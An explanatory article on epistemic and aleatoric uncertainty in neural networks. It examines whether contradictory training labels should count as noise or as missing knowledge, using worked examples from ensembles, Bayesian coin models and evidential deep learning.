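# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deep learning, and when conflicting training data is read as epistemic uncertainty

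## The two kinds of uncertainty and how a neural network reports them

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) comes from chance in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty (from *episteme*, Greek for knowledge) comes from not having learned enough about how the outcome arises. A neural network is a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to examples. The distinction matters for neural networks because they can assign two outcomes a probability of 50% each for either reason.

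Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no book would help them predict the toss.

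The best response to uncertainty often depends on its kind. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier with two difficult pictures. One clearly shows an unfamiliar object, which a human can probably name. In the other, something blocks the object from view, so a human does no better than the classifier and the sensible step is to take a new picture. The kind of uncertainty also matters in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that if the program chooses by total uncertainty, people spend some of their effort labelling inputs that are merely noisy, from which the model has little left to learn.

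The distinction is harder to apply when training data conflict, meaning that the same or nearly the same input appears with different targets. For example, one copy of a chest X-ray might be labeled "pneumonia" and another "healthy". The contradiction might be noise, or it might indicate that the data lack some information about the X-ray or its readers. A network trained on both copies will output a number in either case, and interpreting that number requires knowing how the method computes it.

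### What the two terms mean for a predictor

Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of outcome $y$ given input $x$, and let $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ be the probability computed by a network with parameters (adjustable numbers) $\theta$. In classification, the outcome is one of several classes, and a final softmax operation turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. In regression, the outcome is a number, and the network commonly outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian (bell curve).

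Aleatoric uncertainty at $x$ is the uncertainty about $y$ that remains for someone who knows $p^*(y \mid x)$. Its size is the spread of $p^*(y \mid x)$, measured by entropy or variance. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what $p^*(y \mid x)$ is. Either can be large while the other is small. In an example Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from too little data. Many authors add that more data removes epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

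Aleatoric uncertainty is always relative to a set of inputs, because these definitions condition on $x$. A person who knows the true probabilities given a patient's X-ray may still be unsure of the diagnosis. If $x$ also includes a blood test, $p^*$ is a different distribution, perhaps a much narrower one.

Nobody observes $p^*$ directly outside of simulations, so a method can only report an aleatoric estimate and an epistemic estimate. It computes both from the network's outputs, and they can differ from the actual aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

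### From one network to a distribution over networks

Training usually ends with a single value of $\theta$, the one that makes some loss on the training examples small. For classification the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Suppose one input occurs many times and carries the label 1 in a share $k$ of those cases. The average loss there is

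$$-k \ln p - (1-k)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = k$. Statisticians call a loss with this property, under which the true probabilities are the best possible output, a proper scoring rule. A single network can thus learn an aleatoric estimate from ordinary labels.

A single trained network cannot show how much its answer depends on the particular $\theta$ that training reached. Other parameter values might fit the same examples equally well but give quite different probabilities at a new input. For this reason, Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading the softmax output as the model's confidence. In their sketch of a two-class problem, a network assigns probability 1 to a point far from all training data only because its fitted function continues in that direction.

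Bayesian statistics replaces the single $\theta$ with a distribution. One starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a spread of probability over parameter values before any data, and multiplies it by the probability that each $\theta$ gives to the observed targets:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data $D$. The model predicts by averaging the outputs of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. If the posterior is concentrated near one value, the average is close to that value's output. If it covers values that give different predictions at $x$, the spread of those predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty at $x$. Because each $\theta$ gives a probability distribution over outcomes, the posterior amounts to a distribution over distributions, called a second-order distribution.

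The average alone doesn't show how much the predictions behind it vary. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, one person knows that a coin is fair, while another considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both give heads a probability of exactly one half when they average over their beliefs.

Computing the exact posterior for a neural network is impractical because its normalising constant requires a sum over every possible setting of the parameters. Practitioners therefore use approximations.

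A Bayesian neural network in the narrow sense keeps a distribution over each weight. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. It adjusts the means and variances to bring this distribution as close to the posterior as its form permits. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead draws samples whose distribution approaches the true posterior in the long run, but it takes far more computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from the reference posteriors that the sampling methods provide.

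Dropout sampling takes less work, because it can be used without retraining on any network that already has dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network repeatedly with a new random selection of units each time, and treated the variation among the outputs as model uncertainty. They also proved that training with dropout is a form of variational inference for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model.

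An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default and averages their predicted probabilities. Each network trains on the whole data set, with different random starting parameters and a different random order of examples. Training each network on a random resample of the data instead (bagging) made results worse in the paper's experiments; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

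Every member of the ensemble trains on all the examples, including any that contradict each other, so the members differ only in their starting points and the order of the examples. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) call this variation procedural uncertainty. They distinguish it from data uncertainty, the variation that would appear if one drew a new data set from the same source and trained again. An ensemble is also not a faithful sample from a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues themselves describe Bayesian averaging as gradually selecting the single best model, on the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. They say an ensemble instead combines models and may do better when that assumption is false.

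### Splitting the total in two

Posterior sampling, repeated dropout passes and ensembles all produce $M$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input, with average $\bar p$. Two standard formulas divide the uncertainty of $\bar p$ into an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate.

For classification the measure is entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and with two classes it peaks at $\ln 2 = 0.693$ when both have probability one half. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Start from how far each member lies from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, and take the mean over members:

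$$\frac1M\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\ln\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)} = \frac1M\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\ln p_m(y) \;-\; \sum_y \bar p(y)\ln \bar p(y).$$

The second term on the right has this form because averaging $p_m$ over the members gives $\bar p$. Now the first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the members, and the other is the entropy of the average. The left-hand side is the mutual information $I(y;\theta)$ between the outcome and the parameters. Rearranging,

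$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}.$$

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give identical predictions. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived this split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* and showed that mutual information equals the expected drop in the posterior's entropy from observing the outcome at $x$. Labeling an input with high mutual information should therefore reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

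For regression the measure is variance. Let member $m$ output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. For any distribution the average of $y^2$ equals the variance plus the squared mean, so under member $m$ it is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Average this over the members, subtract the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$, and the total variance comes out as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m^2 - \bar\mu^2}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}.$$

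The last two terms together are the variance of the predicted means, and the identity is called the law of total variance. Depeweg and colleagues derived it alongside the entropy version, and Kendall and Gal (2017) used it with dropout samples in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*

Kendall and Gal also explain how a network learns to predict variance without variance labels. Their loss divides the squared error at each point by twice the predicted variance and adds half the logarithm of that variance as a penalty. The network therefore lowers its loss by predicting high variance where errors stay large and low variance elsewhere. Points with high predicted variance, including mislabelled ones, then have less influence on the fitted mean. When the network classified every pixel in street scenes, the aleatoric estimate was high along the edges of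 objects and for objects far from the camera. The epistemic estimate was high for visually or semantically difficult pixels, including those of a footpath that the model failed to recognise.

Both formulas hold exactly for any set of predictions. The labels under the braces are an interpretation that some researchers dispute. Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

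### Ten members, one average

Take an ensemble of ten networks and a question with two possible answers. In one ensemble all ten members output 0.5. Each has entropy 0.693, the average entropy is therefore 0.693, and the total is 0.693 too, which leaves nothing for the mutual information. In another ensemble five members output 0.99 and five output 0.01. Each member is now nearly certain, with an entropy of only

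$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 = 0.056.$$

The average prediction is still 0.5 and the total still 0.693, so the mutual information is $0.693 - 0.056 = 0.637$.

| Members' probability for answer 1 | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Five at 0.7, five at 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Very many, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
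| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

A user who receives only the averaged prediction cannot tell these rows apart. The evenly spread row represents the coin of unknown bias, and its epistemic estimate is less than a third of the bottom row's. Mutual information gets close to its maximum only when the members make confident predictions that contradict each other. Moderate disagreement, such as 0.7 against 0.3, produces only a small value.

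In a similar regression example, Depeweg and colleagues built a toy data set in which each target comes from $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability, plus noise with variance 1. At $x = 0$ the curves equal 0 and 10. Every member of an ensemble could predict a mean of 5 and a variance of 26 at this input (25 from the gap between the curves, 1 from the noise), which would make the uncertainty 26 aleatoric and 0 epistemic. Alternatively, half the members could follow the sine and half the cosine, each with variance 1, and the same total of 26 would split into 1 aleatoric and 25 epistemic.

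The results from Depeweg and colleagues' own model resembled the aleatoric reading. The aleatoric estimate was lowest near $x = 0.75$, around where the two curves cross and the conflict disappears, while the epistemic estimate rose toward the right-hand side, where training points were few. However, their model was designed for such data. It takes an extra random input, a latent variable that stands for whatever the recorded inputs omit. This lets each setting of the weights produce both curves, which an ordinary network with one Gaussian output cannot do.

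### Models that cannot match the data

*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes a model as misspecified when the true data-generating distribution lies outside the set of distributions that the model can represent. Collecting more data can then bring the model only as close to the truth as the best distribution in that set. Several forms of misspecification matter for conflicting data.

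One is a wrong noise model, where the network can fit the average outcome but its output format cannot represent the true distribution around it. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a point where its lane splits, with recorded steering commands that go either left or right. A network with a Gaussian output of fixed width learns the mean of the two, which steers the car between the lanes. If the network also learns the width, it gets the variance right but still places its single peak in the middle, over a command that no driver gave. A normalizing flow, a network component that can bend a simple distribution into a complicated one, can represent both peaks. When Cervera and colleagues gave the fixed-width Gaussian model a Bayesian treatment, on simulated data with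 two such outcomes, the epistemic estimate vanished inside the training range, because it measured only uncertainty about the mean, which the model had identified correctly. This problem is largely absent in classification, because softmax can represent any set of class probabilities.

Another form is a wrong function class: the relation between input and output has a shape that the model cannot take, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that large neural networks are flexible enough to make this gap negligible in most cases. Jiménez and colleagues reply that flexibility in principle is not flexibility after training. Regularisation, the collection of penalties and tricks that keep a network's fit smooth, biases it away from the truth even when some setting of its parameters would match. Strictly that is bias and not misspecification, but it has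 the same effect on the reported numbers. Suppose the true mean is $f(x)$, the network has settled on $\hat f(x)$, and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$. The predicted variance with the lowest Gaussian loss is the average squared error,

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2,$$

so the network's mistake about the mean goes into the aleatoric estimate. Jiménez and colleagues display this with a deep ensemble on a synthetic curve that oscillates rapidly, and almost without noise, on the left of its range. The members smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way. Their aleatoric estimate there was far too high, and the epistemic estimate stayed low in exactly the region where the ensemble had failed to learn the function.

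The remaining form is a missing input, a variable that helps determine the outcome but is absent from $x$. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when plotted along one feature and separate cleanly once a second feature is added. Whether a model without the second feature counts as misspecified depends on what it is meant to reproduce. It may be correct in the sense that it reproduces the class frequencies given the single feature, but it can never reproduce the process that sorted the examples. Adding the second feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

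### Where contradictions come from

Conflicting data has at least four origins, and the simplest is chance. Two tosses of a coin may give different results even when every condition anyone can record is the same.

Labelling error is another source of aleatoric uncertainty. The outcome was definite but was recorded wrongly, perhaps because an annotator was tired or a spreadsheet row slipped. Researchers imitate such errors by corrupting labels. For instance, de Jong and colleagues swapped the labels of randomly chosen training examples, in steps from none of them to all of them, to raise aleatoric uncertainty without changing the inputs. Real errors tend to be less evenly spread, since people confuse some classes much more readily than others.

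Data can also conflict because its sources differ. Two radiologists may each be perfectly consistent but apply different thresholds for calling a shadow pneumonia. If their readings are pooled without recording who made each one, the same image can appear with both labels. Such data is heterogeneous, meaning that it combines examples from annotators, instruments, authors or sites that follow different input-output rules. The unrecorded source of each example, here the radiologist's name, is a hidden source variable. In the sine-and-cosine data, this variable is the random draw that picked the curve.

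Finally, the input may lack context even when every label is right and every source follows the same rule. At the lane split, for example, left and right are both correct commands, depending on the driver's destination. Cervera and colleagues note that a navigation system would resolve the ambiguity.

All four sources of conflicting labels can produce the same training data. If an input appears a hundred times with fifty labels of each class, you cannot tell from the pairs $(x, y)$ whether the conflict came from a coin toss, a clerk's errors, two radiologists who each keep to their own reading, or an unrecorded destination. The training loss is also the same in every case. The remedies differ. Nothing can remove the randomness of the coin, and the clerk's labels need checking, but the other two conflicts disappear once someone records the radiologist's name or the destination.

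When training data contradicts itself, training could produce an ensemble whose ten members all output 0.5, or one with five members at 0.99 and five at 0.01. If an input's labels are evenly split, the loss at that input is lowest when a network outputs 0.5, which suggests that all ten members would do so and the epistemic estimate would be zero. But training does not always reach the lowest loss, and inputs seldom repeat exactly, so a flexible network can fit the particular label of each near-duplicate and become confident in one direction or the other.

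## The view that conflict is noise and only missing data is ignorance

Under the standard view, contradictory labels are a case of aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who has seen a hundred labels for one input, fifty of each class, has learned that each class occurs about half the time, and another hundred labels would probably split the same way. Epistemic uncertainty arises at inputs unlike any in the training data. The members of an ensemble should therefore agree that both classes are about equally likely for the contradictory input. If some confidently predict one class and the rest confidently predict the other, training has failed to learn the even split in the data.

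This view separates the two kinds of uncertainty by reducibility. Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that remains however much data one collects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same criterion but point out that "reducible" is ambiguous, because one can add information either by collecting more examples or by recording more about each example. Recording more changes the input $x$, and this moves the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty. They therefore hold fixed the inputs, the possible outcomes, the set of functions the learner can choose from, and the distribution that generates the data. Only the number of examples can then grow, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that shrinks to zero as it does.

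Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty (how close the fitted function is to the best one available) and model uncertainty (whether the best one available is the right one). More data removes only approximation uncertainty. The criterion that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would remove therefore works cleanly when the model is well specified, and the standard view is strongest in that case.

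### A coin of unknown bias

Take a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is unknown, and start from a uniform prior. After $a$ heads and $b$ tails the posterior is proportional to $p^a(1-p)^b$, which statisticians call a Beta distribution, and its mean is $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$. If heads and tails have each come up $n$ times, the mean is one half and the total uncertainty is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, whatever $n$ is. The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy over the posterior, and the integral works out to

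$$\mathbb{E}\,H[p] = \sum_{j=n+2}^{2n+2} \frac{1}{j}.$$

With no tosses, the expected entropy is $1/2$, which leaves a mutual information of 0.193. After one head and one tail it is $1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583$, leaving 0.110. After fifty of each it is 0.688, leaving 0.005. The prediction is 0.5 in all three cases, but by the last one nearly all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

Contradictory tosses lower the mutual information almost as fast as tosses that agree. After two tosses, it is 0.104 if both were heads and 0.110 if there was one of each. After a hundred, it is 0.004 if all were heads and 0.005 if they split evenly.

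The reason is a cancellation. Suppose that a share $k$ of $N$ tosses came up heads, with $N$ large and $k$ not too close to 0 or 1. The posterior variance of $p$ is then about $k(1-k)/N$, which is largest for an even split. But the entropy curve bends least there: its curvature is $1/(k(1-k))$. Averaging the curve over a narrow posterior gives a value below the curve's height at the mean, and the gap is half the curvature times the variance:

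$$I \approx \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{k(1-k)}\cdot\frac{k(1-k)}{N} = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

The share $k$ drops out, so to a good approximation the epistemic estimate depends on the number of labels and not on whether they agree.

Something similar holds in regression. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that puts a prior directly on functions, using a kernel $K$ that measures how similar two inputs are. With training inputs $X$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the formula that Hüllermeier and Waegeman give for the predictive variance has this epistemic part:

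$$K(x,x) - K(x,X)\big(K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

The formula for a Gaussian process's posterior variance does not include the targets. If the kernel and the noise variance are fixed in advance, two contradictory targets for the same input lower the epistemic estimate exactly as much as two identical ones.

Conflict indirectly affects epistemic uncertainty when the learner also has to estimate $\sigma^2$. With a weak prior, $N$ targets at one input leave a variance of about $\sigma^2/N$ in the estimated mean. In the sine-and-cosine data at $x=0$, where the variance is 26, a hundred targets would leave about 0.26, compared with 0.01 if the variance were 1. Contradictory targets make the mean slower to learn, but the epistemic estimate still goes to zero as $N$ grows.

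### Why a network settles on the observed frequency

Ordinary training keeps no posterior, so the argument for a network has to go through its loss. At an input with a share $k$ of labels 1, the average log loss has its minimum at $p=k$, and its slope shows how training gets there:

$$-\frac{k}{p}+\frac{1-k}{1-p} = \frac{p-k}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $k$ and positive when $p$ is above it. Gradient descent therefore moves $p$ toward $k$ from either side.

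The two terms show that a label of 1 pushes $p$ up with strength $1/p$, and a label of 0 pushes it down with strength $1/(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ both have strength 2, so equal numbers of each balance. At $p=0.99$ a label of 1 pushes up with strength 1.01, while a label of 0 pushes down with strength 100. If a network becomes confident on evenly split labels, the half it gets wrong therefore push it back very strongly. Its average loss on these labels is 2.31 at $p=0.99$, compared with 0.69 at $p=0.5$.

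This holds for every member of an ensemble, whatever its starting parameters. If every member can output $k$ at this input without fitting other inputs worse, and training reaches the minimum, they will all output $k$, so their predictions will not differ here.

### Kendall and Gal's test with less data

In 2017 Kendall and Gal tested the reducibility criterion on two networks that process images. One estimated the distance to every pixel of a photograph, using the 400 training images of Make3D. The other assigned every pixel of a street scene to one of 11 classes, using the 367 training images of CamVid. They trained each network separately on a quarter, half and all of its images, and estimated epistemic uncertainty from 50 dropout passes. They also tested the networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes unrelated to the training images. The figures below are averages over all test pixels.

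| Share of training images | Test images | Depth: aleatoric variance | Depth: epistemic variance | Classes: aleatoric entropy | Classes: epistemic variance (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Same data set | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Same data set | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Same data set | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | Indoor scenes | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
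| All | Indoor scenes | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

With four times the training data, the epistemic estimate fell by 64% for depth and 31% for classes, while the aleatoric estimate for depth hardly changed. Kendall and Gal concluded that more data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, and that only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images.

The depth results fit that conclusion better than the class results do. The aleatoric entropy for classes rose by almost 50% when the training data increased from a quarter to half of the dataset, then fell back. On indoor scenes it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although the paper states that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't increase for such images. Oddly, the network trained on all of Make3D had a lower epistemic estimate for depth on indoor scenes (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of Make3D had on Make3D itself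 (7.73). Training on more Make3D images had apparently lowered the epistemic estimate even for a kind of scene that was absent from the training data.

Kendall and Gal varied how much data the networks had and how familiar the test images were, but not how much the labels contradicted each other. Their results therefore support the claim that missing data appears as epistemic uncertainty, while the claim that conflict is noise rests on the mathematics.

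### Separate measures for conflict and ignorance

The idea that conflict and ignorance need separate measures is older than deep learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace it to Yager's 1983 work on sets of probability distributions, which distinguished conflict (also called discord) from non-specificity, or having too many candidates left. They equate conflict with aleatoric uncertainty and non-specificity with epistemic uncertainty. The motivation is that probabilities must add up to one, so a learner who knows nothing about a coin gives heads the same probability, one half, as someone who knows the coin is fair.

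One way around this is to use degrees of plausibility, which need not add up to one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe such a method for two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, and credit it to a 2014 paper by Senge and colleagues. Each hypothesis $h$ gets a plausibility equal to its likelihood $L(h)$, the probability it gives to the data, divided by the highest likelihood of any hypothesis. A class is plausible to the extent that some plausible hypothesis clearly favours it:

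$$\pi(+1)=\sup_h \min\!\Big(\tfrac{L(h)}{L_{\max}},\ \max(2h(x)-1,\,0)\Big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the probability of $+1$ under $h$. The formula for $\pi(-1)$ has $1-2h(x)$ in place of $2h(x)-1$. The two degrees of uncertainty are

$$u_e=\min\big(\pi(+1),\pi(-1)\big),\qquad u_a=1-\max\big(\pi(+1),\pi(-1)\big).$$

Epistemic uncertainty is thus the degree to which both classes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. Before there are any data, both classes are fully plausible, so $u_e=1$ and $u_a=0$. The outcome may still be random, but no data have shown this yet. As tosses of a fair coin accumulate, $u_a$ rises to 1 and $u_e$ falls to 0.

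Subjective logic, a theory of belief developed by Audun Jøsang, starts from counts of evidence instead. Let $e_k$ be the evidence for class $k$ out of $K$ classes, and let $S=\sum_k e_k+K$. Each class receives a belief $b_k=e_k/S$, and the rest is vacuity, the uncertainty due to lack of evidence:

$$u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

Dissonance is the uncertainty due to evidence that conflicts. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, give it as

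$$\mathrm{diss}=\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq k} b_j\,\mathrm{Bal}(b_j,b_k)}{\sum_{j\neq k} b_j},\qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_j,b_k)=1-\frac{|b_j-b_k|}{b_j+b_k},$$

with the balance set to 0 if either belief is 0. Balance is 1 when two classes have equal support. Dissonance is therefore high when the classes have a lot of evidence between them and it is evenly matched. With 50 pieces of evidence for each of two classes, $S=102$, so vacuity is $2/102\approx 0.02$ and dissonance is $100/102\approx 0.98$.

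A neural network can produce these numbers if its last layer outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class instead of softmax probabilities. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (Li, Li et al., 2024) explains the evidence as a weighted count of the training examples that support a class. In one example, three classes have evidence of 3, 12 and 12, which gives a vacuity of 0.1 and a dissonance of 0.744. Adding 1 to each class's evidence gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several classes. For two classes, this is the coin's posterior, so all the measures can be compared on the same tosses.

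| Heads and tails seen | Mutual information | Average entropy | $u_e$ | $u_a$ | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.110 | 0.583 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.104 | 0.458 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.005 | 0.688 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.004 | 0.051 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Vacuity depends only on the number of tosses, and mutual information depends almost entirely on it. The plausibility measure $u_e$ also depends on whether the tosses agree. It is 0.62 after two tosses that conflict and 0.17 after two that agree, because it measures doubt about which class to favour, and conflict prolongs that doubt. After fifty heads and fifty tails it is still 0.18. So even a method built to separate conflict from ignorance counts a small conflicting sample partly as ignorance, and it needs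 many labels before it stops doing so.

Some belief theorists go further and class conflict as epistemic however much data there is. Guo and colleagues' survey classes both vacuity and dissonance this way, arguing that more evidence can reduce either. For dissonance, that depends on the evidence. Doubling the evidence from 50 against 50 to 100 against 100 raises dissonance from 0.98 to 0.99, while adding a hundred pieces to only one side, to make 150 against 50, halves it. An investigator can hope for such one-sided evidence when witnesses disagree about a settled fact, such as who killed President Kennedy, which is the survey's own example of epistemic uncertainty. More tosses of a fair coin can't be expected to provide it.

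Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, likewise treat conflict as part of epistemic uncertainty, because subjective logic describes beliefs, not frequencies. Their network outputs a separate plausibility for each class. If two classes both have plausibility 0.9, the product rule gives 0.81 to confusion (the evidence fits both) and 0.01 to ignorance; if both have 0.1, the two numbers swap. They would expect a model that knows dogs and wolves to have high confusion on a picture of a husky. This conflict comes from features the classes share, and it can occur even if every husky in the training set had the same label.

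Even people who use the same formulas disagree about the classification. Li and colleagues, including Jøsang and several others who wrote the 2022 survey, equate dissonance with data uncertainty, another name for aleatoric uncertainty. Most of this disagreement is about the word "epistemic", and nobody in it claims that having fifty labels that conflict with fifty others is the same as having no labels.

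### Conflict as a reason to ask for a label

Sharma and Bilgic (2017), in *Evidence-based uncertainty sampling for active learning*, found that a program that chooses examples for people to label should favor those with conflicting evidence. If conflict were irreducible, the program should avoid them. A classifier may be undecided because it has strong evidence for both of two classes, or because it has hardly any for either. Sharma and Bilgic distinguished these cases by measuring how much evidence an example provides for each class. For instance, an email full of words typical of both spam and office mail would provide conflicting evidence, while one of three common words would provide insufficient evidence. A classifier could give both emails a 0.5 probability of being spam, and ordinary uncertainty sampling would treat them alike.

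Sharma and Bilgic compared the strategies on several real-world data sets. Choosing examples with conflicting evidence helped learning most, and did much better than either ordinary uncertainty sampling or choosing examples with insufficient evidence.

Sharma and Bilgic measured conflict among the features of one example, not among the labels people had given it, so their result does not contradict the standard view. While a classifier is still learning how much weight each feature deserves, an example whose strong features support different classes is informative, because its label shows which features the classifier has overrated. The uncertainty in such a case is therefore reducible. If people had already labelled the same email a hundred times and split evenly, one more label would add almost nothing.

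Later methods use both measures. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* (2020) splits a network's predicted entropy into vacuity and dissonance. It chooses examples to label mainly by vacuity at first, when evidence is scarce, and increasingly by dissonance later. Hoarau (2023) also accounts for the uncertainty that human labellers introduce into the labels, and proposes a strategy based on discord and non-specificity. Both treat conflicting examples as worth labelling, at least for a time. Such methods need a way to tell whether more labels will settle a conflict, and a high dissonance score alone is not enough.

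### What the view assumes

The coin calculation works because the hypotheses included $p=0.5$, so the posterior could concentrate on a value that represents the conflict. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe version space learning, which has no such hypothesis. It considers only hypotheses that assign each input one definite class, and it discards any that contradict a training example, so all of its uncertainty is epistemic. If the same input appears once with each label, every hypothesis contradicts one of the two examples and is discarded. A network with a softmax output can represent conflicting labels as class probabilities, but the coin result applies only if the network can output the observed label frequency at that input while also fitting the data around it. Misspecified models can fail to do this in several ways, with different effects on the epistemic estimate.

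The calculation also assumes that future outcomes come from the same mixture as past ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a run of tosses lets you estimate a coin's bias only if nobody swaps the coin. If the two radiologists with different thresholds each keep reading half of all X-rays, then 0.5 is the right probability for a borderline image, and a hundred of their pooled past readings are enough to be sure of it. If one of them retires, the right probability moves close to 0 or 1, but the epistemic estimate is still 0.005.

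The number of labels can also be misleading, because the $N$ in $1/(2N)$ is the number of independent draws. Suppose the hundred readings came from two radiologists who never change their minds, and a third from the same pool will read the next image. The data then contain only one independent vote for each answer. A learner that took the source of its labels into account would have a mutual information of 0.110, as in the coin's second row, rather than 0.005.

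## The view that conflict shows something the model does not know

The hundred readings of one X-ray, split evenly between "pneumonia" and "healthy", look random to anyone who sees only the labels, but someone who also knows which of the two radiologists gave each reading can predict every label. According to the opposing view, real conflicts are usually like this, with the apparent noise coming from a variable that nobody recorded. Reporting such a conflict as aleatoric would then mistake missing data for inherent randomness. Engineers and physicists worked with versions of this idea well before deep learning, and some have built it into their routine calculations.

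### A label that depends on the modeller

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers who analyse risk and reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model. They call it aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees no such possibility. An uncertainty can therefore go from aleatory to epistemic when a better instrument becomes available, even if the system itself stays the same.

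Under this criterion, unlike Kendall and Gal's, a conflict is epistemic even if more labels would not resolve it, as long as the modeller can see how to explain it, for instance by adding an input.

A single quantity can also involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the wind load on a building. The wind's randomness is aleatory, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so their model of that randomness has epistemic uncertainty, which more records would reduce.

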